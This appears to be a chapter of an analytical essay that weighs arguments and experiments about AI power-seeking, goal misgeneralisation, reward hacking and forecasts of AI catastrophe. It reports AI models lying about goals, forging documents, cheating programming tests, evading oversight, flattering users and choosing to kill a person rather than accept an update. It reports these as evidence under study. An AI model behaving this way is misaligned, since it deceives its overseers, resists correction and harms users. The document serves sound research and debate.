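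AI developers do have measures that rise with capability, such as METR's time horizon. Fermi's team knew from theory that the reaction would sustain itself when their ratio reached zero. No comparable theory links a particular time horizon to a particular danger, so a developer who sees the horizon double doesn't know how many more doublings would be safe. The probability that a model gives a specified harmful answer is closer to a neutron count, because it can rise before the first incident. But unlike uranium, some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Building up gradually also requires every step short of the threshold to be survivable, and people who say that superintelligence allows only one try deny that every step would be.

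Setting bounds is the hardest condition to meet. An argument like Drexler's can support a lower bound on ability, because human brains show that physics permits general intelligence, just as cells show that it permits molecular machinery. A claim that a system is safe needs an upper bound on harm, which the calculation about the air provided. That calculation could ignore most details of an explosion because every explosion conserves energy. Learning machines also conserve energy, but nobody has found a conserved quantity that limits which goals they acquire or whom they deceive.

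Some writers on AI have tried to get general results from the mathematics of agents. In *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) cite early space flight and the miniaturisation of text as precedents. Richard Feynman argued in 1959 that known physics would allow someone to write an encyclopaedia on the head of a pin, and in 2007 scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an even smaller area. Muehlhauser and Hibbard propose to study future AI in the same way, by proving what broad classes of idealised agents would do. They describe results showing that some agents built to maximise a reward would take control of the signal that delivers it, and others identifying designs that avoid this.

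They admit they are stretching Drexler's method and that their models may not lead to useful designs. The comparison with rockets is also weaker than it looks. Every rocket obeys Newton's laws, so the rocket equation applied even to rockets nobody had built. A theorem about reward-maximising agents applies to a trained network only if the network behaves roughly like such an agent, which researchers can find out only by experiment.

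## General theories of agents and the experiments that test them

The best-known arguments about the danger of advanced AI start from what any capable goal-seeker would do, however engineers built it. If these arguments are right, a forecaster can ignore most details of training. Experimenters can check at least two of the premises on existing systems: that training can give a system goals its designers did not intend, and that more capable systems pursue their goals more consistently.

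### Predicting the result without the moves

An amateur playing chess against a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as a grandmaster. The amateur can still predict the result. The Elo rating system puts a number on this. A player rated d points above an opponent should score, on average,

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, with one point for a win and half for a draw. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about AI since the 2000s, argues that people can forecast in the same way that a superintelligent system would achieve its goals, without knowing how. The forecast partly escapes Popper's objection, because nobody has to anticipate the discoveries the system would make.

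An amateur playing chess against a grandmaster knows that the grandmaster is trying to win. If the grandmaster were letting a grandchild win, the formula that predicts results from chess ratings would be useless. People usually disagree about what a trained system's goal is, so theorists have looked for behaviour that would serve almost any goal.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) credits Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell with the hypothesis that highly intelligent agents tend to seek power. Bostrom used the term "instrumental convergence" for the general claim that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue many of the same means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. For example, a robot can't fetch coffee if someone has switched it off, and money helps with both curing a disease and opening a casino.

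### The theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalised part of this claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They describe the world as a set of states, the actions available in each state, and where those actions lead. A reward function gives every state a number, its reward. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible over time.

Suppose a robot can enter either the state Off, which it can never leave, or a workshop, from which it can enter one of three other permanent states, A, B or C. The robot maximises its average reward over a very long time, so only the final state matters. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to Off, A, B and C. Off gets the highest reward in six of them, so the optimal policy avoids Off in the other 18, or three-quarters.

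The proof takes each reward function that makes Off the best state and swaps the rewards of Off and A. The new function makes A the best state, so the robot avoids Off. Different functions stay different after the swap, so at least as many functions favour avoiding Off as favour Off. The argument works because the workshop's futures include a copy of Off's single future, with A in place of Off.

The theorem extends this to larger worlds. As *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates it, if two actions lead into separate regions, and the first region contains a copy of the second, then moving into the first tends to be optimal. "Tends to" means that if we start with any probability distribution over reward functions and rearrange the rewards among the states in every possible way, more of the rearrangements favour the larger region than the smaller.

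Turner and colleagues define a state's power as, roughly, the average reward an optimal agent could get from that state across many possible reward functions. If each permanent state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, Off has a power of 0.5. The workshop has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three such numbers.

The original result guarantees only that at least half of the rearrangements favour keeping options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised this to three-quarters for one of the original examples, and showed that the tendency gets stronger as the larger region contains more copies of the smaller one. With n copies of Off, the share in the robot example is n/(n + 1). The paper suggests that only one in a million reward functions of this kind may make it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

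### What follows from the theorem

The robot in the workshop has more power than a robot that is switched off, but it controls nobody. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the leading theorems of this kind face five challenges. He also objects to the wider argument from instrumental convergence to catastrophe, because even if resources help with most goals, it doesn't follow that agents are likely to pursue them to the point of disempowering humanity.

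The theorem also requires that the agent can't reach one region from the other. If the robot could switch itself back on, Off would lead to the same futures as the workshop, and the theorem would give no reason to avoid Off. Death and permanent shutdown meet this condition, but many everyday choices don't.

A more serious problem is the meaning of "most". The theorem counts rearranged reward functions equally, much as the no-free-lunch theorem counts worlds equally, but developers don't choose reward functions at random. They might give the robot its highest reward for staying off after a request. Swapping the rewards would still produce functions that make it resist, but nobody has to train on those. A defender can answer that the reward in training doesn't determine the goal a system ends up with, and that an accidental goal is more like a random draw. That seems fair, but the probability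 of each accidental goal depends on the inductive bias of training, and the theorem doesn't supply those probabilities.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumed for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are chosen at random. Using decision theory, he found that such an agent, if rational, would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards preserving its own desires, and towards choices that give it more choices later. He found no such bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, including acquiring resources, and concluded that the result supports Bostrom's forecast of catastrophe weakly at best.

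An action can also be unlikely even when an agent is biased towards it. If an agent has 1,000 possible plans, and seizing power is ten times as likely as each of the others, its probability is 10/1,009, or about 1 per cent. The probability of seizing power would be far higher if most of the other plans also involved it along the way. A general theorem leaves out the details of the agent's situation that would show which case applies.

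Trained networks aren't optimal either. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* treats optimal policies as a reasonable stand-in for highly intelligent agents. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* replaces optimality with the weaker condition that changing some setting can redirect the decision-maker from one outcome to another. If a training method can steer the robot to Off, A, B or C depending on the reward, then most rewards steer it away from Off, even if the robot doesn't act optimally. The result no longer assumes perfect intelligence, but it still counts all settings equally.

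### Ngo and Yudkowsky on expected utility

The theorem tells forecasters little unless future systems behave like agents with goals. Yudkowsky's reason for expecting them to is expected utility theory, which says that an agent should choose the action a with the highest value of

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o given the action and U(o) is how much the agent values that outcome. The usual argument for the theory is that agents who violate it waste resources. Suppose someone will pay £1 to swap an apple for a banana, £1 to swap the banana for a cherry, and £1 to swap the cherry for an apple. After three swaps they have the same apple and £3 less.

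In a 2021 written exchange, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over whether this theory justifies Yudkowsky's confidence in it. Ngo, an AI researcher, asked which successful predictions people had made with it. Yudkowsky first cited the Apollo programme. Evolution selected people for life on the savanna, yet they also went to the Moon. Ngo replied that he wanted predictions rather than illustrations.

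Yudkowsky then said that the theory rarely gives advance predictions, because people had already noticed most of what it implies. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people enjoy sex. Sceptics give evolutionary psychology no credit for this because everyone already knew it, but the prediction could have been wrong, since people might have evolved to enjoy rolling down hills instead. Similarly, the theory of agents predicts that if a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, they will look for another way that avoids the regulation. He said the theory makes the same kind of claims about things nobody can check yet.

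Ngo objected that any theory can do this. He said people have often overestimated how well an elegant theory fits data they had already seen, and that advance predictions are about the only reliable protection against this mistake. He also thought a theory with such strong implications about unbuilt machines should lead to new discoveries about things that already exist. Probability theory, for instance, produced the central limit theorem, which has had many uses its inventors did not foresee. Yudkowsky answered that by this standard he could count every algorithm that uses expected utility as a success for his theory, but he thought that was too easy. He said people had only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and human beings, and should reason from them as carefully as they could.

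Earlier in the exchange, Ngo and Yudkowsky had discussed one of Yudkowsky's abstractions that mattered less than expected. In 2008 he had stressed recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself better at improving itself. AI then advanced a long way through larger networks and more computing power. Yudkowsky regards his argument as correct but about a different subject, namely systems that were already very capable. Ngo replied that such an argument depends on an unstated premise that nothing else will make the abstraction less relevant, and fails if that premise is false. Yudkowsky accepted this and said that people should state the premise. Arguments from expected utility need the same premise, because another surprise in how developers build AI could make that theory less relevant.

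### A test on bacteria and the Carnot limit

Readers continued the dispute in the comments, where one defender of the theory offered a prediction that he had not seen anyone test. Bacteria convert some chemicals into others, often by several routes. If evolution has made them use resources efficiently, we should be able to assign each chemical a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more in total than its products.

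Suppose one reaction turns A plus a unit of energy into B, and another turns B back into A without recovering the energy. Let a, b and e be the values of A, B and the energy. The cell should run the first reaction only if b is at least a + e, and the second only if a is at least b. These conditions can't both hold if e is above zero, so the cell should never run the two reactions together.

He expected exceptions, because cells sometimes burn energy to hold a concentration steady or to respond quickly. He thought that biologists who investigated an exception would most likely find that the cell got something useful from the apparent waste. Another reader objected that this seemed to protect the theory from any failed prediction, and asked what could prove it wrong. The defender answered that this was also a prediction, and that if biologists looked and found no benefit, he would count that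 as a very big strike against the theory. Lakatos thought a defence should work this way, by making a new claim that could fail. But confirming this prediction would show that natural selection produces efficient cells, which is only indirect evidence about what gradient descent produces.

Another commenter answered the same objection with a comparison to thermodynamics, in which the Carnot limit caps the efficiency of any heat engine. The limit is 1 − T₂/T₁, where T₁ and T₂ are the temperatures of the hot and cold sides in kelvin, so an engine working between 600 K and 300 K can turn at most half of the heat into work. If an engine seemed to exceed the limit, the commenter would look for a hidden source of energy before doubting thermodynamics. The commenter would change their mind if there were enough such engines, or a rival theory that explained both those engines and the older observations.

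### What would count as failure

By Ngo's standard, a wrong advance prediction counts against expected utility theory. A long absence of new predictions can't refute the theory, but it is a reason to withhold confidence from it. In later comments, Ngo explained that he wanted predictions mainly to tell a precise abstraction from a suggestive metaphor. Expected utility is precise in a casino, but that doesn't show that it applies precisely elsewhere, just as the precision of fluid dynamics in a pipe doesn't show that it governs the economy because money "flows".

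Yudkowsky's standard is harder to apply. He told Ngo, "There is something forbidden in my model that is not forbidden in yours." He also made one advance prediction, that a large network trained until it solves many novel problems will assign weights to outcomes and to possible futures, and use them to divide its resources between plans. A network that solved such problems without doing this would contradict his prediction. But when Ngo pointed out that people don't experience the instinct against killing as a means to anything, Yudkowsky attributed this to people's poor understanding of their own goal-directed structure, not to a departure from that structure. He might give the same reply to a critic who found a network that appeared to have no goals.

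Any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that gives 1 to exactly what the agent did and 0 to everything else. So utility theory rules out any behaviour only after someone limits what utility can depend on, such as money or a cell's supply of energy. Ngo had asked Yudkowsky early on what a person's utility function is defined over, which seems to be the central question.

Yudkowsky is right that old evidence can support a theory that predicts it. But the Moon landings would be about as likely if people had flexible learned habits, curiosity and a talent for cooperation, with no single set of weights behind them, so the landings barely favour one account over the other. Yudkowsky said he would be far more confident if he had a formal theory backed by detailed advance predictions, as in thermodynamics. Without one, his argument justifies concern about goal-seeking systems better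 than it justifies near-certainty.

### Weighing three anchors

In *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor* (2022), the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt recommends using such theories alongside other "anchors", or reference classes broadly similar to future AI, rather than relying on the theories alone. A follow-up post, *Anchor Weights for ML* (2022), gives each anchor a rough weight.

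| Anchor | Weight | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current AI systems | 4 | Which trends and failures may continue | Misses abilities that appear only at larger scale |
| Thought experiments, such as imagining a perfect optimiser | 2 | Failures that no existing system shows | Ignores most facts about real networks |
| Humans | 0.3 | Abilities that people have and AI still lacks | Encourages forecasters to assume human motives |

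He gives a weight of 3 to complex systems, such as ecosystems and organisations, and small weights to evolution, the economy and a few others. He gives humans little weight, partly because they are a single example. He cares less about the exact numbers than about the ratio between current systems and thought experiments, which he puts at 2 to 1. He thinks 1 to 2 is also defensible, but he rejects 5 to 1 in either direction. He also says that if a hypothesis comes from one of his three main anchors and he can't rule it out after an hour's thought, he gives it at least a 30 per cent chance of eventually gaining support from the other two.

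One reader objected that the weights mean little without a specific question, since a future system might resemble people in some respects and not in others. Steinhardt agreed that specific questions are better, but thought the weights would expose disagreements that people usually leave unstated.

In the series summary, *More Is Different for AI*, Jacob Steinhardt says he disagrees with the philosophical approach most about how far experimental findings generalise. He thinks findings from well-chosen experiments generalise surprisingly far. One case he cites is adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that cause a network to make a mistake. Networks have gained new abilities since researchers described these inputs in 2013, but as far as he knew in 2022, every type of network was still vulnerable, and the main partial remedy was the same for all of them. He also cites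 mid-twentieth-century biologists who studied viruses that infect bacteria. Some colleagues doubted that anything so simple could be informative, but the work led to the discovery of enzymes that became the basis of genetic engineering.

Steinhardt acknowledged that all life shares an ancestry and that AI systems do not. A reader added that those biologists already knew a lot about the complex organisms they hoped to understand. Visitors from another planet who had seen only *E. coli* might conclude that intelligent life on Earth reproduces by splitting in two. Steinhardt answers that findings carry over when a mechanism makes them do so, and that people often identify the mechanism only afterwards. This is a good reason to run the experiments, but it is less helpful to someone who has to decide today which findings will last.

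### A learned goal that differs from the intended one

The argument for goal misgeneralisation came before the experiments. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization* that training selects a network for its behaviour during training, and that several goals can produce the same behaviour there. If a trained network came to pursue a goal of its own, that goal might only have correlated with the intended one in the training data. The network would then keep its skills in new situations but use them for the wrong purpose.

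Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues produced the first demonstrations in 2021. They trained an agent on a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. In another game, the agent earned rewards by opening chests, each of which used up a key. After training on levels where keys were scarce, it played levels with more keys than chests and kept collecting keys it could not use.

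The experimenters also trained agents on levels where the coin was sometimes in a random place. The more often this happened, the less often the agents ran past the coin. This is because collecting the coin and running right earn the same reward unless some levels put the coin elsewhere. If 5 per cent of levels do, an agent that always runs right can miss the reward in those levels, and training can then correct this behaviour.

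In 2022 Rohin Shah and colleagues showed the same kind of failure in an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order. The agent trained alongside an expert and learned to follow it. When paired with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner too, although it was losing reward at every step.

These results confirmed an advance prediction and contradict the view that a competent agent must have learned the intended goal. But they don't favour Hubinger and colleagues' theory over the more ordinary explanation that the agent learned to rely on an accidental cue. Image classifiers were already known to do this, for example by using grass to recognise cows in photographs, so a theorist could have predicted the coin result without mentioning goals. To separate the two theories, researchers would need to show that the agent plans towards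 the end of the level. The evidence from the maze network described earlier comes a little closer to showing planning, because experimenters found internal signals for two of the things that attracted the network.

### Whether failures become more systematic

If capable systems turn into consistent pursuers of goals, their failures should become more consistent too. In 2023, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggested instead that more intelligent entities tend to be less coherent, or more of a "hot mess". In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, measured whether current models are becoming more or less coherent.

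They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures have no consistent direction. The study adapted this formula to each task.

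| Model's answers, equally often | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| 6 or 14 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| 12 or 16 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 20% |
| 10 or 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about how the model would act in situations that matter for safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Because models often reason longer on harder questions, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were substantially more incoherent.

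The effect of model size was less clear. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more coherent errors on easy questions but less coherent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, the team trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance, so they learned to aim for the minimum sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

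Hägele and colleagues therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence counts against a simple version of the claim that systems become more coherent as they become more capable. It also bears on Yudkowsky's prediction, which suggests that networks should behave more consistently as they solve harder problems.

But error-incoherence is a ratio, so it can rise even as a model becomes more reliable. In the last two rows of the table, the error falls by 90 per cent and both bias and variance shrink, yet incoherence rises from 20 to 50 per cent. Tasks that are hard for one generation also tend to be easy for a later one, and on easy tasks the errors became more coherent as models grew. If that pattern holds, today's hard tasks may eventually show the same trend. Averaging several attempts also helps, because it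 divides the variance by the number of attempts and leaves the bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues point out that this is often impractical for actions in the world, which a system can't undo and retry.

The choice of tasks limits the conclusion more than the arithmetic does. Each task has a known right answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe that training had not rewarded the models for giving any other. Where training does reward the wrong thing, they would worry that bias comes to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model would pursue the wrong target more accurately. Consistently giving a wrong answer in a science exam is also very different from having a goal. The study measured how models fail at what they were trained to do, while the theories about power-seeking concern systems that succeed at something else.

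### When a model learns to cheat its tests

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study by Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright and colleagues that Anthropic published in November 2025, examined such a case. Developers train models to write programs by rewarding code that passes automatic tests. A model can sometimes pass without solving the problem, for instance by making the program stop early and report success. Researchers call this reward hacking. The study investigated what else a model learns when it learns to do this.

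The researchers started with a pretrained model and told it about such tricks, either in extra training documents or in the prompt. They then trained it on real programming tasks that Anthropic had used to train its products, choosing tasks whose tests a model could exploit. As they expected, it learned to exploit them. On unrelated tasks, it also cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals, although none of the training had rewarded this. Some of the misconduct involved evading human oversight. Further training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks that involved using tools.

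This resembles emergent misalignment, but here the model learned the bad behaviour because training rewarded it, not by copying examples. The most informative result was that when researchers told the model in its training instructions that exploiting the tests was acceptable, the other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent, although the model still exploited the tests more than 99 per cent of the time.

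Two theories predict different results here. If the model had learned to seek a high score by any means, and misbehaved elsewhere in pursuit of that goal, permission to exploit the tests should have made little difference to the misbehaviour, because the model earned the same rewards for the same actions with or without permission. The persona account described earlier implies that permission should matter a great deal, because an obedient assistant would then exploit the tests just as a cheat would. The result favours the persona account over this version of the reward theory. It doesn't rule out reward-seeking in a more capable system, which might have reasons to hide it.

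### Whether it can happen, and how often it will

The researchers in all of these experiments on unintended goals and reward hacking set up the conditions for the behaviour they were studying. Langosco and colleagues put the coin in the same place in every level, and MacDiarmid and colleagues taught their model reward hacks and picked tasks where those hacks worked. This is a sensible way to find out whether a behaviour can happen, because one clear case refutes the claim that it never does. It also gives researchers something to study and try to prevent.

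How often the behaviour will arise unprompted is a separate question. The overall rate is the sum, over all the kinds of situation a system meets, of

share of situations × rate of the behaviour in that situation.

An experiment measures the second factor, the rate of misbehaviour in a situation that the experimenters chose. Suppose a model misbehaves in 40 per cent of trials. If the trial's conditions occur in one conversation in 50,000, they lead to misbehaviour in one conversation in 125,000. If they occur in one conversation in 50, the rate is one in 125. The laboratory result is the same in both cases, and a critic who calls the set-up artificial is making a claim about the first factor, how often the conditions occur. Even the lower rate would produce about 80 incidents a day in a service with ten million daily conversations.

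For reward hacking, the first factor depends on whether developers leave exploitable tests in training, whether a model discovers the exploits without being told about them, and whether later training removes the side effects. MacDiarmid and colleagues used real training tasks, which makes it more plausible that developers would leave such tests in than an invented game would, but they told the model about exploits it would otherwise have had to discover. More trials of the same design would measure the 40 per cent more precisely but leave the first factor unknown. To estimate the first factor, researchers have to count outcomes when developers train systems in the usual way and people use them for ordinary work.

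## What deployed systems show, and whether forecasts of AI catastrophe can be tested

Millions of people use AI systems every day, so there is now a large record of how these systems behave outside laboratories. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) saw support in this record for their forecast that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Their critics that year saw evidence against the forecast, and complained that Yudkowsky and Soares would not accept anything about present systems as evidence against it.

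### The "alien drives" theory

Yudkowsky and Soares published the forecast in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their thesis, which *IABIED Book Review* quotes, is that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. They argue that training shapes a system's behaviour without determining its preferences. Many different preferences would produce helpful behaviour in training, and most of them would be disastrous in a system powerful enough to pursue them without limit. They compare training to natural selection, which favoured people who passed on their genes, yet people still invented birth control.

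*Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, on the book's website, accepts that current AIs are helpful, or at least harmless, to most users most of the time. It says this would be true of an AI that deeply wanted to help, and equally of one with stranger drives that happen to coincide with helpfulness in ordinary conditions. It looks at unusual conditions to tell the two apart.

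They list six cases. In tests, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, forged legal documents and tried to write self-spreading malware. In a scenario Anthropic constructed, nine out of ten models chose, or at least acted out choosing, to kill a person rather than accept an update. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks, xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT flattered its users absurdly after an update. The last case is a group of incidents in which chatbots encouraged users' delusions.

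ChatGPT will say that nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions, but it has encouraged such delusions hours into a conversation. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as early evidence that an AI can know what friendly behaviour is without being motivated to behave that way. They acknowledge that the model may instead lose access to this knowledge in a long conversation.

They give friendly behaviour much less weight. They argue that developers train a model until it says it is friendly, so it would say so whatever was going on inside, just as a model can play a sea captain without becoming one. This is sound as a point about likelihood ratios. Behaviour that training directly rewards is likely whether friendliness is easy or hard to instil, whereas misbehaviour that developers tried to remove is more surprising if friendliness is easy to instil. But good behaviour in situations unlike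 the training data is better evidence than a model's description of itself, and the critics say there is a great deal of it.

### Whether the incidents look alien

The main reply came in November from Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three have a stake in the question because they co-founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. Erdil and Besiroglu also worked on the correction to the Chinchilla scaling law described earlier.

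They argue that all six behaviours are human. For example, a model that imitates Hitler is showing a human drive, because Hitler was a real person and an antisemite. The behaviours are also rare, since most chatbots, like most people, are not antisemitic. They conclude that the list supports a "human drives" theory better than a theory of alien drives.

The persona account would also lead us to expect the behaviour in these six cases, because people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and models learn from text that describes all of it. It explains a second list on the same website less well. That list includes conversations between models that turn into gibberish, and a Claude model that kept walling Minecraft players into a small box to protect them. A LessWrong writer who signs as S.K. adds a GPT-4o persona that was preoccupied with spirals and told users to post messages about them. Faulty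 skills could produce such odd behaviour as easily as alien drives could, and nobody has separated the two explanations.

Even if AIs had human drives, that would not be very reassuring. One reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum called the issue a red herring, because a superintelligent person with selfish preferences would be dangerous too. S.K. says that keeping AIs with human drives safe could be as hard as it would have been to keep the Germans from Nazism. Barnett and colleagues answer that Yudkowsky and Soares favour enhancing human intelligence, and that anyone who accepts superintelligent humans should accept AIs that are morally similar to them. S.K. replies that one enhanced human could not destroy and rebuild a civilisation alone, while AIs would coordinate with each other far better than people do.

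How rare the behaviour is also depends on what triggers it. The instruction that allegedly caused the Grok incident, quoted by S.K., told the model not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. An employee wrote it for ordinary use, not to attack the model. A behaviour that is rare across all conversations can therefore still result from a small, routine change by a developer.

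Barnett and colleagues also reject the comparison with natural selection. Natural selection can change only the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly, and they think it is more like upbringing. Their example is that someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending at interest will reliably condemn it too. S.K. replies that people have kept having extramarital sex in societies that taught them it was wrong.

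The experiments on emergent misalignment are better evidence than either analogy. The result surprised researchers, so direct control of a model's parameters doesn't by itself make its behaviour predictable. But researchers later found a way to prevent emergent misalignment, so they can at least learn how training affects behaviour.

### Whether the theory had made any predictions

Barnett and colleagues' more serious criticism is about method. They ask that a theory of hostile superintelligence also make predictions about earlier systems, and they call a theory that makes none "functionally unfalsifiable". They say it would be unreasonable to demand an actual hostile superintelligence as proof. In their account, Yudkowsky and Soares predicted neither language models nor how easy it would be to make systems as capable as today's friendly, and afterwards said that their theory had been compatible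 with both.

They also claim that the theory most naturally predicts AIs plotting to kill everyone, which people rarely if ever catch them doing. This is unfair because, as S.K. points out, no current model could survive without people or take over from them, so a model with hostile goals would gain nothing by trying.

Duncan Sabien, who endorses the book, claims that MIRI's core predictions about systems at the present level are coming true, and mentions deception, hacking and brittle proxies. There is some support for this, since Hubinger and colleagues' argument for goal misgeneralisation came two years before the first demonstrations. "Never making clear predictions in advance" is therefore too strong a description of this school of thought, though it fits the book better. However, a prediction of "deception" that specifies no rate or condition is easy to satisfy once millions of people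 use a system.

Some defenders deny that the arguments need this kind of support. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum said that many arguments about AI risk are necessarily logical, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. The commenter added that when researchers demonstrate it earlier, people dismiss the set-up as artificial. Both points are fair, but a logical argument about trained systems needs premises about what training does, and researchers can already test those premises.

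The book's thesis is falsifiable in Popper's sense, because it would be false if people were living alongside a superintelligence built with current techniques. Unfortunately, that observation can't come in time to inform the decision to build one. Years without catastrophe are not evidence against the thesis while no such system exists. People need to test the underlying theory that current techniques produce preferences that would be disastrous in a stronger system.

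### Predicting the end without the middle

Matthew Barnett had made the same complaint before the book came out. In May 2024 MIRI (2024) announced that it would try to persuade major powers to halt frontier AI development. Commenting on the post, Barnett wrote that "MIRI researchers rarely provide any novel predictions about what will happen before AI doom". By his account, several people at MIRI put the probability of doom this century above 80 per cent unless the world pauses, while he put it below 20 per cent. He thought a model that justifies such confidence should also yield distinctive predictions about the years before doom.

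According to Barnett, Yudkowsky answers that endpoints are easier to predict than intermediate points. Barnett called this a cop-out, but other commenters gave examples to support it. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, yet the chance that it survives an hour is about one in 10¹⁸. Forecasters can estimate the climate in 2100 without knowing the weather two months ahead.

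Another commenter noted that people who can predict such endpoints can usually predict something along the way. A climate model that projects to 2100 also projects the climate in 2040. Someone who knows that the atom has a half-life of one minute can't predict when it will decay, but can predict that about 500,000 of a million such atoms will remain after a minute, give or take 500. Physicists came to trust the half-life through such intermediate predictions.

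Barnett accepted that some endpoints are easy to predict. In chemical reactions, for example, theory and experiment both show that the mixture will settle into an equilibrium. But he had seen no comparable argument that advanced AI would lead to one particular equilibrium. His position seems right. Someone can believe that superintelligence is possible without knowing when it will arrive, just as Leonardo da Vinci could infer from birds that people could fly without knowing when they would. Putting the probability that superintelligence kills everyone above 80 per cent requires much stronger support.

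### Whether untestability cuts both ways

The best-known defence of MIRI in that discussion came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who publishes detailed forecasts of AI and describes his views as similar to MIRI's but less extreme. After talking with Barnett in person, he wrote that "Falsifiability is a symmetric two-place relation". He argued that calling theory X unfalsifiable is shorthand for saying that X and some rival Y make the same predictions. Y is then equally unfalsifiable, so this is no reason to reject X. He thinks the theories of doom and their rivals make the same predictions until it is basically too late. He considers this unfortunate for us, but doesn't think it makes the theories less plausible.

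The argument had come up earlier on LessWrong, in the comments on *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself*. A critic, 1a3orn, said that if someone predicted that an asteroid would destroy us, we would want to know where in the sky to see it before moving underground. An opponent answered with the analogy of a dog sitting in a burning room. People who say the fire will kill the dog predict that the room will get hotter, and anyone who thinks the fire will go out would disagree. But someone who thinks the dog will somehow survive the heat makes the same prediction, so it can't distinguish those two views.

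Kokotajlo is correct in terms of likelihood ratios, almost by definition, since evidence that favours X over Y disfavours Y relative to X by the same amount. But a commenter objected that falsifiability in the ordinary sense is not symmetric. No finite wait can contradict the theory that Jesus will return, because it sets no deadline, but his return tomorrow would refute the theory that he never will.

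Kokotajlo replied that waiting still provides a little evidence. Suppose that under the first theory the probability of a return on any given day is one in 10,000. No uneventful day refutes the theory, but each one multiplies its odds by 0.9999. After 10,000 such days, the odds have fallen to about 37 per cent of their starting value.

The same commenter described a third theory, on which the sky could be green or not green. No colour would refute it, but it has to divide its probability among all the outcomes it allows, so the evidence will favour a theory that rules some of them out and turns out to be right. If one theory correctly predicts ten independent yes-or-no results with certainty, and another gives each result a probability of one half, the odds shift by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, in favour of the first.

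A fairer version of Barnett's complaint compares how likely each theory made the friendliness we observe. Suppose language models had a 0.5 probability of being mostly friendly under the alien-drives theory, and 0.9 under the theory that friendliness is easy. Observing that they are mostly friendly then multiplies the odds of the alien-drives theory relative to the other by about 0.56. This is evidence against the alien-drives theory, even if its defenders always allowed for friendly models, but it doesn't refute the theory.

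Turner, whose theorem on power-seeking appears above, made the related point in the same discussion, under the name TurnTrout, that if observations have made MIRI more confident, other observations would have made it less confident. This follows because a person's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have after seeing the evidence. Someone at 50 per cent who expects to see a certain result with probability 0.8, and would then move to 55 per cent, must drop to 30 per cent if it doesn't appear. So anyone who cites the six incidents as support has to say how much a cleaner record would have lowered their confidence.

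One commenter replied that people also change their minds by reasoning, as a mathematician does on finding a proof, and Turner agreed that his point covered only empirical evidence. Another commenter said their confidence had grown mainly from watching other people give bad arguments for optimism. That view yields the prediction that "we will continue to not have a clear theory of alignment", as the commenter put it, but the prediction is about researchers, and we can learn little from it about a trained network's goals.

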